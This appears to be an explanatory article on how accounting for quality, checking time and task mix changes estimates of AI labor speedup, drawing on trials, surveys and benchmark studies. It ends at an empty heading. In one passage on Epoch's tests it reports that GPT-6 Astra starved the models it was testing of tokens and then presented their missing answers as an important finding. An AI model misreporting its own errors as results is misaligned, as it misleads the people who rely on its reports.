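# How quality adjustment changes estimates of AI labor speedup

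## What a speedup figure measures

Labor speedup is the factor by which AI raises the effective output of an hour of work. At a speedup of 2, someone using AI does in one hour what would otherwise take two. A speedup below 1 means that AI slows the worker down. Employers want this number when they decide how much to pay for AI. Forecasters want it for AI research in particular, because AI that makes its own developers faster could lead to better AI sooner, which would speed them up further.

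Published speedup figures vary widely. Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that leading models could complete a set of office tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a speedup of about 0.84. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

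These figures don't contradict one another because they measure different things. The hundredfold figure compares an expert's working time with a model's running time, without counting the time a person would need to read the result. The trial timed people until they finished real programming work. METR's doubling concerns the rate at which one company's models improve, which depends on computing power as well as labor.

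### From a stopwatch reading to a forecast

The naive speed ratio is the time a person takes to do a task divided by the model's running time, with nothing added for briefing the model or for checking and fixing its output. The name comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper behind the hundredfold figure. *GDPval* defines its "naive ratio" as one that leaves out differences in quality and the time it takes to put the output to use.

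To turn that ratio into a measure of work done, an analyst first needs a quality bar, the standard a piece of work must meet to count as done. The bar is much lower for notes to oneself than for a report that a regulator will read. A model might always produce acceptable notes but rarely an acceptable report, so the same five minutes of running time can yield a lot of usable work or very little.

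Someone then has to check whether the output meets the quality standard. This verification time is needed even if nothing is wrong. If the output falls short, a person also spends revision time repairing or redoing it until it passes. An escaped defect is an error that passes the check and takes up time later, often somebody else's.

All of this concerns a single task. People do many kinds of task in a week, and AI helps with some of them enormously and with others not at all, so the speedup of a worker depends on the task mix. The mix isn't fixed, either. When AI makes a certain kind of task cheap, people do more of it, including work they wouldn't have bothered with before. Only after settling which mix to use can an analyst state a labor speedup. (For researchers, the same quantity often goes by the name of researcher uplift.)

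The AI progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the overall growth of AI capabilities. It is usually smaller than the labor speedup, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and working faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra (2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress there, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

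### The basic formula

For one task, the speedup that matters to a worker or an employer is this:

> speedup = unaided time ÷ (briefing + waiting + checking + revision + later correction)

Briefing is the time a person spends writing the instructions and collecting the files. Waiting is the time the person loses while the model runs, which can be much less than the running time because people can do something else in the meantime. This multitasking can also make the time spent on each task hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists this among the problems with its developer trials, since many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once.

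The times for revision and later correction are averages over many tasks. An average of 60 minutes for later correction could mean that every report needs an hour of correction, or that nine in ten are fine and the tenth contains an error that takes ten hours to fix. Both cases give the same result in the formula, but they are quite different for the person who gets the tenth report.

Later correction is also the easiest term to leave out, since it happens after timing has stopped. Lijo illustrates this with two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six. Measured by these times, the first analyst has a speedup of 2.6 and the second a speedup of 15. But the second analyst's brief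 goes to a client with two wrong figures, and if correcting them takes more than 28 minutes of anybody's time, that brief took longer overall. Lijo calls counting only the analyst's time the stopwatch view and counting later correction as well the ledger view, and argues for the ledger view, which seems right for any work that other people rely on.

The same rules have to apply to the numerator, the time the work takes without AI. People working without AI also check their own work, have supervisors who review it, and make mistakes that need fixing later. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include the time to review a model's output but not the time to review a human's, although such review is common in the jobs they studied. An analyst who counts review time only for AI output will underestimate the speedup.

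### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show how the terms work. A certain kind of report takes a person 600 minutes. A model produces one in 5 minutes while the person waits.

| Time counted on the AI side | Total minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Model's running time only | 5 | 120 |
| Plus 90 minutes of checking | 95 | 6.3 |
| Plus 120 minutes of revision | 215 | 2.8 |
| Plus 15 minutes of briefing and 60 of later correction | 290 | 2.1 |

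Most of the fall comes at the first step, and would have done so whichever type of human time the table had added first, because the denominator starts at only 5 minutes. By the last row, the model's speed barely affects the result. A model that ran twice as fast would raise the naive ratio from 120 to 240 but leave the full speedup at 2.1. Halving the revision time would raise the full speedup to 2.6.

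Counting review and later fixes for a report that a person writes alone raises the speedup. If they add 90 minutes, the comparison is 690 minutes without AI against 290 with it, and the speedup is 2.4.

### Why the whole job speeds up less

Suppose reports like this one make up a quarter of the person's job, and AI doesn't speed up the rest. In a 40-hour week, the ten hours of reports shrink to a little under five, and the other thirty hours stay the same. The same work now takes about 34.8 hours, so the whole job has sped up by a factor of only 1.15.

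This is Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much a machine gains when one of its parts gets faster. The part that does not speed up limits the whole. If p is the share of the original time that goes to the faster part, and s is the speedup of that part, then:

> overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

With p at one quarter and s at 2.1, the speedup for the whole job is 1.15. Replacing 2.1 with the naive ratio of 120 gives 1.33, the same to two decimals as an infinite s, because even if the reports took no time, the worker would still have thirty hours of other work. The large difference between 2.1 and 120 therefore becomes a difference between 15% and 33% for the whole job. If the faster part is nine tenths of the job, the difference remains large, at 1.9 against about 9. How much quality adjustment matters for the whole job depends heavily on how much of the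 job AI touches.

The law also applies within a task. Lijo points out that however good the drafts are, the worker still has to write the instructions, wait, and check, so the speedup can't exceed the unaided time divided by the total time those steps take. In the invented example, they take 110 minutes, which caps the speedup at 5.5 even if no report needs a correction. Getting past the cap requires faster checking or good grounds for doing less of it.

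Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. In a July 2026 note on researcher uplift, METR (2026) used a more general formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input, such as code, makes up for less of another, such as judgment. At an elasticity of zero, extra code can't make up for less of anything else, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At higher values the gain is larger, because researchers can rely more on the inputs that AI has made faster to produce.

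A speedup figure that covers many tasks also depends on how they are averaged. In another invented example, one task goes from 10 minutes to 20 with AI, and a second goes from 600 to 300. The time ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their plain average is 1.25, which would mean that tasks took 25% longer with AI. Yet total time fell from 610 minutes to 320, a speedup of 1.9. Lijo recommends comparing totals, arguing that a manager who asks about time saved means hours. This is a sensible default, though headline figures often come without the averaging method.

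### Trials, surveys and takeoff models

Estimates of labor speedup come largely from experiments and from asking people. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) randomly assigns people or tasks to a group with AI or a group without it, then compares the results. If developers chose when to use AI, they might use it on the easy tasks, which would make AI seem to save more time than it does. Random assignment evens out such differences on average. An RCT can't measure the speedup on any particular task, because a developer who has fixed a bug with AI can't then fix it for the first time without AI.

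Surveys collect workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, among other things, how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Surveys are cheap, and researchers can run them inside AI companies, where trials are hard to arrange. But respondents have to estimate what would have happened in a month without AI. METR warns that people answer such questions poorly, and an earlier METR study found that developers overestimated how much time AI was saving them. METR considers trials more carefully controlled, but expensive and hard to translate into the quantity of interest. Surveys share that last problem when the quantity of interest is AI progress, because neither the time taken to fix a bug nor a worker's opinion measures how fast AI is improving.

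Takeoff models try to cover that remaining distance with quantitative forecasts of how fast AI capabilities will grow once AI does much of the research that improves AI. Their inputs include the labor speedup and assumptions about computing power and about how quickly good ideas become harder to find. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes economic models in which automated research produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate. In such models, faster research improves AI and better AI speeds up research, so an error in the initial speedup estimate can grow with each cycle.

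### When leaving quality out understates AI

Adjusting for quality can also raise a speedup estimate, although most of the corrections so far have lowered it. People sometimes produce better work with AI than they would have alone, and comparing only the times then misses part of the gain.

Besides time saved, Lijo defines excess escaped defects as the share of finished work that contains an error when people use AI, minus the share when they don't. The figure is negative if AI catches more of the worker's mistakes than it adds. A trial with physicians, which Lijo lists among the published results, shows why measuring only time can mislead. The doctors who had AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning.

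In one study of office work, AI saved time and seems to have improved the work as well. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compares work on 220 professional tasks, each done once by an expert without AI and once by an expert using it. The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, a speedup of 1.3. GLM 5.2, an AI model, then did the same tasks on its own, and its work matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it matched or beat the work done without AI. This suggests that the AI-assisted work was better, and that adjusting for quality would raise the speedup above 1.3. The evidence isn't especially firm, because another AI model judged the work, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons checked.

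To account for a better product in the formula, an analyst can estimate how long an unaided person would need to match the quality of the assisted work. If an unaided person would have needed 900 minutes to match the invented report, which took 290 minutes with assistance, the speedup is 3.1 rather than 2.1.

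## Generation speed, rough drafts and finished work

The simplest way to compare a model with a person is to compare their writing speeds. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. A model that generates 50 tokens a second therefore writes about 2,250 words a minute, far more than anyone can type. The ratio between the two speeds depends on what the person is doing during the time measured.

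### Human and model rates

People speak at 125 to 185 words a minute, according to *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, a review of speech aids. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses 160 for a speaker giving a presentation and 120 for an advanced typist copying a manuscript. The average typing speed is 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). Someone typing whatever comes to mind, without stopping to revise, might manage 60.

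Finished prose takes much longer to write than a rough draft. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, a paper on AI and scholarly writing, the economist Fourie (2026) imagines a native speaker who needs an hour to write a publishable page and a researcher with slower English who needs three. At 500 words a page, the native speaker writes 500 words an hour and the other researcher about 167. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and real rates must vary a lot with the subject.

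| What the person is doing | Words per minute | Lead of a model at 50 tokens a second | Lead at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 14 | 210 |
| Copying text, advanced typist | 120 | 19 | 280 |
| Typing freely, no revision | 60 | 37.5 | 560 |
| Finishing prose, native speaker | 8.3 | 270 | 4,050 |
| Finishing prose, slow in English | 2.8 | 810 | 12,150 |

Thinking produces no words to count, so Zheng and Meister measure it in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, a player takes a few seconds to pick one thing out of about a million, which is 20 bits, or at most 10 bits a second. Expert typing also comes to 10 bits a second, because English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Their results for other tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary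 digits to 30–50 for recognizing objects, so 10 is a rough figure. Text from a model at 50 tokens a second carries about 190 bits a second, 19 times the human rate.

As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this measure counts only choices that change the outcome of the task. For example, pressing a key harder adds no information, because the text stays the same. By the same rule, a token that a model generates and discards should count only if it affects the finished work.

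The 50 tokens a second in the table is a realistic speed for a leading model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens a second, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed. The 750 figure comes from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than usual.

Generating text 14 times faster speeds up the whole task by less than that. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that the service completed the office tasks in GDPval, the OpenAI test behind the hundredfold figure, 5.6 times faster. Amdahl's law gives that result if generation took up about 88% of the original running time and the rest, such as running programs, didn't speed up. Er writes for Cerebras, the chip company that powers the service, and Cerebras ran the test itself.

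### How many tokens a finished report takes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, setting out the problem, trying an approach, identifying a mistake and starting again. Each token of this reasoning takes as long to generate as a token of the answer, but most of the reasoning never appears in the answer. It is like the notes a person types before writing a report and then throws away. The report may depend on those notes, but their words would not count toward how fast the person writes reports.

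Comparing a model's 2,250 words a minute with a person's 500 words an hour wrongly counts every token the model generates as finished text, while the person's rate already includes time for thinking, false starts and revision.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A person who finishes 500 words an hour needs four hours for a 2,000-word report. A model generating 50 tokens a second could write 2,000 words straight out in 53 seconds, about 270 times as fast. But if reaching the same standard takes a million tokens of reasoning, drafts and retries, the model needs 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. Its speedup falls to 0.72, which means it is slower than the person, even though it still generates 50 tokens a second.

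> finished words per minute = 60 × tokens per second ÷ tokens per finished word

In the example, the model uses 500 tokens per finished word, so it finishes 6 words a minute, while the person finishes 8.3. They would work at the same speed if the model used 360 tokens per word, or 720,000 for the whole report.

A million tokens is a realistic amount. In December 2024 the leading system on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real bugs in open-source software, used around 8 million tokens on a single problem. The model probably read some of those tokens rather than writing them, and reading takes much less time.

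Models also differ widely in how many tokens they need. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, with 85% fewer output tokens. At equal generation speeds, Sol would have produced its output in 15% of the time Opus took. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which tracks models on a common set of tests, therefore lists time per task alongside tokens per second. In November 2026, GPT-6 Luna on its low setting was the fastest, at 0.6 minutes per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest scores, on its two highest settings.

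The job in the example takes 5.6 hours if the model generates all million tokens in a single sequence. If 900,000 of them belong to ten separate drafts that can run in parallel, the longest sequence is 190,000 tokens and the job takes about an hour. At 750 tokens a second, even the full sequence takes 22 minutes. A slow model can still save labor, because the person doesn't have to watch it run. Someone who spends 10 minutes on the briefing and an hour checking a report that needs no fixes has a labor speedup of 3.4, even if the model took longer than they would have.

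### Erdil on processor speed

Erdil (2024) argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* against inferring AI's thinking speed from its hardware, which sometimes leads people to far larger speed ratios. Synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, so people who compare the two might conclude that AI thinks ten million times faster than they do.

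A chip needs many ticks to do anything useful. On the Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI, fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, has to take about 100 microseconds to make good use of the chip. Erdil considers a typical model with about 100 layers and at least two multiplications per layer, each of which must wait for the previous one. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

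The chip can serve many requests during those 20 milliseconds, so its total output is much higher. But each token in a text depends on the tokens before it, so spare capacity doesn't speed up any one line of reasoning. Erdil also puts the brain's computing power at around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's later H100 chip and enough to run a language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they were much better at working in parallel.

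Erdil discusses quality in replies to commenters. A model with fewer layers generates text faster, but the text tends to be worse. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took less time per token than its successor GPT-4, yet Erdil would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any task of some difficulty. A system built for one narrow job can also be very fast, but it gives up breadth. Erdil argues that anyone who ignores this would have to call a calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4.

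One commenter calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what an average developer writes, "setting aside quality". The commenter conceded that models could write little except boilerplate, which Erdil saw as a reason not to use the measure. Another commenter proposed timing people and models only on tasks that both can do, preferably the harder ones, and thought models were 10 to 100 times faster on those tasks. Erdil agreed that AI could be faster at particular tasks but wouldn't call that faster thinking.

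The task-by-task comparison seems better for measuring labor because it includes a minimum standard of quality. It counts a model's speed only on tasks the model can do, however quickly the model generates text. The drawback is that those tasks may be a small part of somebody's job.

A third commenter thought that whenever AI has been able to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil's counterexample is chess in 1997, when programs on ordinary computers could match the top players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. Erdil also suspects a selection effect: people say AI can do a task once it beats the best humans, and by then it is usually fast as well. Another commenter objected that long thinking times had historically helped human players more than programs.

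Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second has turned out not to be a limit. Cerebras stores the whole model on very large chips, so the hardware doesn't have to keep fetching it from separate memory. OpenAI also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the limits of generation speed, argues that generation could become much faster. It suggests that a programming job that took 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware might one day take 10 milliseconds, partly because written reasoning is wasteful and could be much shorter.

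The trade-off between speed and quality has held up better. Willison's blog series *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* covers several fast systems. OpenAI's Codex-Spark generates over 1,000 tokens a second, but it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and in Willison's informal test it drew a much worse pelican on a bicycle. A chip from the startup Taalas reaches 17,000 tokens a second running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Customers can also pay more for speed. At its launch in February 2026, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.5 times as fast at six times the price. Er reports no loss of quality for Ultrafast, so better hardware can ease the trade-off, at least for those with access to it.

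### What a token is worth

Another way to correct for quality is to ask how much human work each token replaces:

> speed ratio = tokens per second × seconds of human work replaced per token

The lead of 270 holds only if each token replaces 5.4 seconds of a person's work, since a token is three quarters of a word and the person takes 7.2 seconds per word. In the million-token example, the model replaces four hours of work, so each token replaces only 0.0144 seconds. Multiplying that by the model's 50 tokens per second gives 0.72 again.

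The value of a token also matters for forecasts of automated research. Training a large model takes so much computing power that the same chips can afterwards run a huge number of copies of it. As a rough lower bound, the world's chips could generate 23 million tokens a second from any model that a developer can afford to train. There are far fewer than 23 million AI researchers, so if a token were worth a second of a researcher's work, AI would already be contributing much more than all of them together. AI should therefore overtake human researchers while each token is still worth far less than a second of their time.

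In an invented example with 100,000 researchers at work at any moment, AI matches their combined output when a token is worth 1/230 of a second of one researcher's work. A single copy running at 50 tokens a second then does about a fifth of one researcher's work, even though it generates words 270 times as fast as a person produces finished ones. The AI would do the research by reasoning at length, dividing problems into small pieces, and generating many candidate solutions and picking the best. Takeoff models do this kind of conversion between tokens and researcher time in more detail.

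This argument assumes that quantity can make up for quality. The essay on generation speed suggests that picking the best of ten quick attempts could match a model ten times the size, but that requires some way to recognize the best one. If a hundred mediocre research ideas don't add up to a good one, people will keep doing most of the research until models have good ideas, and AI will then overtake them by a wide margin. An average value per token can also mislead, because a model's tokens might be worth a lot on some tasks and nothing on others.

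### When drafting is part of the work

A draft replaces a person's work only if the person no longer has to do that work. In some kinds of writing, people find out what they think by drafting. Fourie describes an economic historian with an archive, a familiar explanation and a document that doesn't fit it. If the historian asks a model for a draft before putting the problem into words, the model will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation. The historian can still edit it, but the task has changed from building an account out of the archive to comparing revisions of a finished text.

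Fourie expects people in this position to drift toward the draft's framing and to stop looking for alternatives too early. A fluent draft makes this worse, since it has few visible mistakes to slow the reader down. Fourie says nobody has tested these predictions on scholars. There is better evidence for a related worry, that people who delegate the writing don't build the judgment they would have gained by doing it themselves. In education experiments, students' assisted work improved while their unaided ability fell.

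If the worry is right, timing only the production of a draft will overstate the speedup on such work. Suppose the four-hour report takes two and a half hours to think through and an hour and a half to word. A model that supplies a full draft at once appears to save nearly all of the four hours. But someone who needs to understand the argument still has to spend two and a half hours on it, before or after the draft arrives, so the speedup can't exceed 1.6. This limit doesn't apply to a routine report whose conclusions are already settled.

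The order can also be reversed, so that a person works out the argument and dictates rough notes, and the model turns them into finished prose. Fourie recommends that writers give their own account first and delegate the language afterward. Dictation suits this order because speaking is about three times as fast as average typing, and the notes don't need to be well written. If dictating the notes and correcting the result takes 20 minutes instead of the hour and a half spent on wording, the report takes 170 minutes and the speedup is 1.4.

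The gain is much larger for Fourie's researcher who writes English slowly, even if the model, the notes and the finished report are identical in both cases. At three hours a page, the same four-page report takes 12 hours, including nine and a half on the wording. If the model cuts the wording time to the same 20 minutes, the speedup is 4.2.

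## How studies treat differences in quality

When AI changes both how long a job takes and how good the result is, researchers estimating the speedup can ignore quality, count only work that meets a minimum standard, report time and quality separately, or assign a value to quality and combine it with time in one figure. This choice can determine whether AI appears to help.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 trial at Boston Consulting Group in enough detail to try all four. The researchers gave 373 of the firm's consultants a business problem involving company data and interviews, which they chose because it lay just outside what OpenAI's GPT-4 could do. Some consultants worked alone, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. Those who worked alone averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84% of them got the right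 answer. The two groups with GPT-4 together averaged 28.5 minutes, and about 65% got the right answer, a drop of 19 percentage points.

| Treatment of quality | Result for the consulting problem |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | Speedup of 1.3 |
| Count only correct answers | Speedup of 1.0 |
| Report side by side | 1.3 times as fast, 19 points less often right |
| Price it, with a wrong answer costing as much as a right one earns | Speedup of 0.6 |

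The price in the last row is invented, but the consultants with AI would have come out behind even if a wrong answer cost only a tenth of what a right one earned. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the trial is a poor guide to how current models would do on the same problem. The same arithmetic applies to any model that saves time but makes more mistakes.

### Counting output alone

Ignoring quality doesn't distort an estimate of speedup if the work is equally good with and without AI, but a count of finished work can't show whether it is. Research papers, for example, are easy to count but hard to judge.

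In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. They looked for abstracts whose wording resembled AI text, treated an author's first such paper as the point when that author started using AI, and compared these authors with similar researchers who hadn't started. AI use was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology), and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

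The increase also varied with the author's background. It ranged from 24% for researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names and positions in English-speaking countries to 89% for researchers on bioRxiv with Asian names and positions in Asia. This fits Fourie's example of a researcher who writes English slowly and so gains most from help with wording.

These figures would imply labor speedups of 1.24 to 1.89, but only if adopters worked the same hours as before and their papers were as good. The data include neither hours nor a direct measure of quality. Apparent adoption dates may also be skewed toward productive periods, because researchers can only show up as adopters by posting a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the increase.

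The study looked at quality indirectly. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Polished, complex language had been a rough sign of careful work, and AI made it easy to produce.

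An analyst can't use the reversal to adjust the paper counts for quality, because it compares elaborately written AI-assisted papers with plainer ones. The adjustment requires comparing the *extra* papers with those the same people would have written anyway. At constant hours, an 89% increase in papers is a speedup of 1.89 if the extra papers were just as good, and no speedup if they were worthless. The reversal does show that editors and reviewers can no longer use elaborate writing as a quick sign of quality. They now spend more time on close reading, which isn't counted in the authors' output. The papers in the data date from June 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models, so the size of the increase has probably changed since.

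### Counting only work that is good enough

With a minimum standard, the speedup is the ratio of acceptable pieces of work per hour:

> speedup = (pass rate with AI ÷ pass rate without AI) × (time without AI ÷ time with AI)

The result depends heavily on how good the output must be to count as acceptable. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output on text-based tasks from a U.S. government list of what people do at work. Raters with experience in the relevant jobs scored each output from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it, with 7 or more meaning that it needed no edits.

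| Bar | Success rate, all 41 models | Projected for leading models in 2030 | Speedup if failures are worthless and checking is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7) | 60% | 88–97% | 2.5 |
| As good as an average worker (8) | 49.7% | 85–96% | 2.0 |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% | 78–91% | 1.4 |

The last column is a simple calculation, not a finding of the paper. It assumes that a person redoes every failed task from scratch, so a 60% success rate leaves 40% of the original work.

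The strictest quality bar adds a delay of about three years at the success rates measured so far. The paper's trend implies that the odds of better-than-average work grow by roughly 60% a year, so going from 27% to 60% takes about three years. By 2030 the delay shrinks to 1.5 to 2.5 years, depending on task length. These numbers are rough because the trend comes from models released over only about fifteen months. Mertens and colleagues consider their projections a fast scenario.

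Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a much tougher test. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace with a Google account, about as much context as a new hire would get, and one attempt without help. Staff then graded the results against the standard for employees.

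Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average in October 2026. That score is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Newer models tried again a month later in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but again no model met the employee standard.

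Older models succeeded on 60% of the tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study, while much stronger models failed every task in Epoch's. Better models can't explain a lower score, so the difference must come from the tasks and the standard for success. The raters in Mertens and colleagues' study judged answers of up to 700 words to prompts that contained all the necessary information, on tasks already screened for whether AI could save time. Epoch's tasks required models to find the information, use software and decide what mattered. Epoch's test also has a selection effect, because models will keep failing a test that drops tasks as soon as AI can do them. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

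A pass rate doesn't show how close the failures were to passing. In 2025 the data company Scale AI tested AI agents on complete freelance projects, and the best one succeeded on 2.5%. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the professional standard a client would accept, and 35.7% had problems such as missing source files, cut-off videos or empty folders. A design that needs an hour of polishing counts as zero, just as an empty folder does, even though the design can save a freelancer a lot of time. A pass rate also gives no credit for work that is far better than required.

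### Reporting time and quality side by side

Many trials report time and quality separately and leave the reader to combine them. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, describes an early example. In early 2023 they gave 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and grant writers, writing tasks such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. With ChatGPT, time fell by 40%, a speedup of about 1.7, and grades from experienced professionals rose by 18%.

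Multiplying 1.7 by 1.18 to get a speedup of 2 assumes that a press release's value is proportional to its grade. The grades ran from 1 to 7, and there is no reason to think that a press release graded 6 is worth exactly 20% more than one graded 5. It might be worth the same to one client and three times as much to another.

Noy and Zhang required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so that any difference in grades would come from ChatGPT rather than from time spent. Grades rose by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the main trial, but the group was so small that the result could have been chance.

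The averages also combine people whose gains differed. Both those who had done poorly on a first task without AI and those who had done well became faster, but only the first group's grades rose, by one or two points. An employer with a strong team would therefore see the time savings but little of the 18% quality gain.

Quality also has several dimensions, and the writing trial measured only some of them. Graders scored the writing, content and originality, but the tasks didn't depend on precise facts and nobody checked any. A third of the people with ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Most of the others made only superficial changes, and on average the ChatGPT users got no better grades than the raw output did. Noy and Zhang expected the time savings to be smaller in jobs where somebody has to check the facts.

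The consulting trial shows how much the choice of quality measure can matter. Graders rated how coherent each consultant's recommendation was, apart from whether it was correct. The average was 5.9 for people working alone, 6.9 for those with GPT-4 and 7.3 for those who also had the prompt guide. Correct answers went the other way, from 84% to 71% to 60%. Had Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported only time and coherence, AI would have seemed to improve both. (They think the consultants relied on it too much.)

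Another 385 consultants worked on inventing and marketing a new product, through 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well. Those with AI finished about 25% sooner, completed 12% more of the tasks and got clearly better grades. Adding the prompt guide raised the average grade from 5.7 to 5.9 but made people about 7% slower than GPT-4 alone. Reporting speed and quality side by side doesn't show whether the higher grade was worth the extra time.

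### Putting a price on quality

Putting a price on time and quality lets a study compare them in the same unit. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) did this by tying participants' pay to the quality of their work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or analyzing a product test. Each person received either one of 13 AI models, chosen at random, or no AI. Experts in the same field graded the work out of seven. A grade of 2 or more earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more earned an additional $15 bonus.

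AI raised earnings before bonuses from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, an 81% increase that came entirely from speed. The average grade also rose, from 3.3 to 3.9. Including bonuses, earnings rose from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, or 146%. Accounting for quality therefore raised the speedup from 1.8x to about 2.5x.

How far the speedup rises depends on the bonus. Of the extra $1.06 a minute, $0.56 came from speed and $0.50 from better grades. If people had worked the same way for a bonus of $5, the speedup would have been about 2x, and for a bonus of $45 it would have been more than 3x. The pay scheme also implies that a report graded 2 is worth half as much as one graded 5, and that a 7 is worth no more than a 5. Many clients would pay nothing for a 2. A single figure like 146% depends on all of these judgments, and readers can't adjust for them from the figure alone.

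The choice also affects forecasts. Merali estimates that AI could raise U.S. productivity by about 20% over a decade. This estimate is the product of the share of work exposed to AI, labor's share of costs, and the expected gain on each task. The expected gain starts from the 81% and assumes that better models cut task time by 8% a year. Starting from 146% instead would raise the productivity estimate to 31%.

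Both percentages pool very different tasks. On analysis and writing, AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute. On tasks that required working with other software, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34, which could have been chance. Participants could use AI only through a simple chat page, not the agents that now do much of this work, so the smaller figure is probably out of date.

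Merali also graded the models' unedited output on the analytical tasks. These grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People working alone averaged 3.5, and people working with AI averaged about 4.3 whether the model was weak or strong. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

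Merali's explanation is that people can improve a draft only if it is slightly better than what they could write themselves, and that they edit anything much better down toward their own level. People may instead stop working once a draft seems good enough. The bonus gave nobody a reason to aim for a 6 or 7, but that can't fully explain the average of 4.3, which is too low to earn the bonus.

In either case, the experiment measured what people did with AI, and they achieved much less than the best models made possible. Someone who submitted the strongest model's draft unedited would have saved time and usually earned the bonus. It is less clear that an employer could safely make this a rule, because the employer would need to know in advance which drafts to leave alone. In the consulting trial, for example, leaving GPT-4's answer unedited would have been a mistake.

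### Graders and the standard for people

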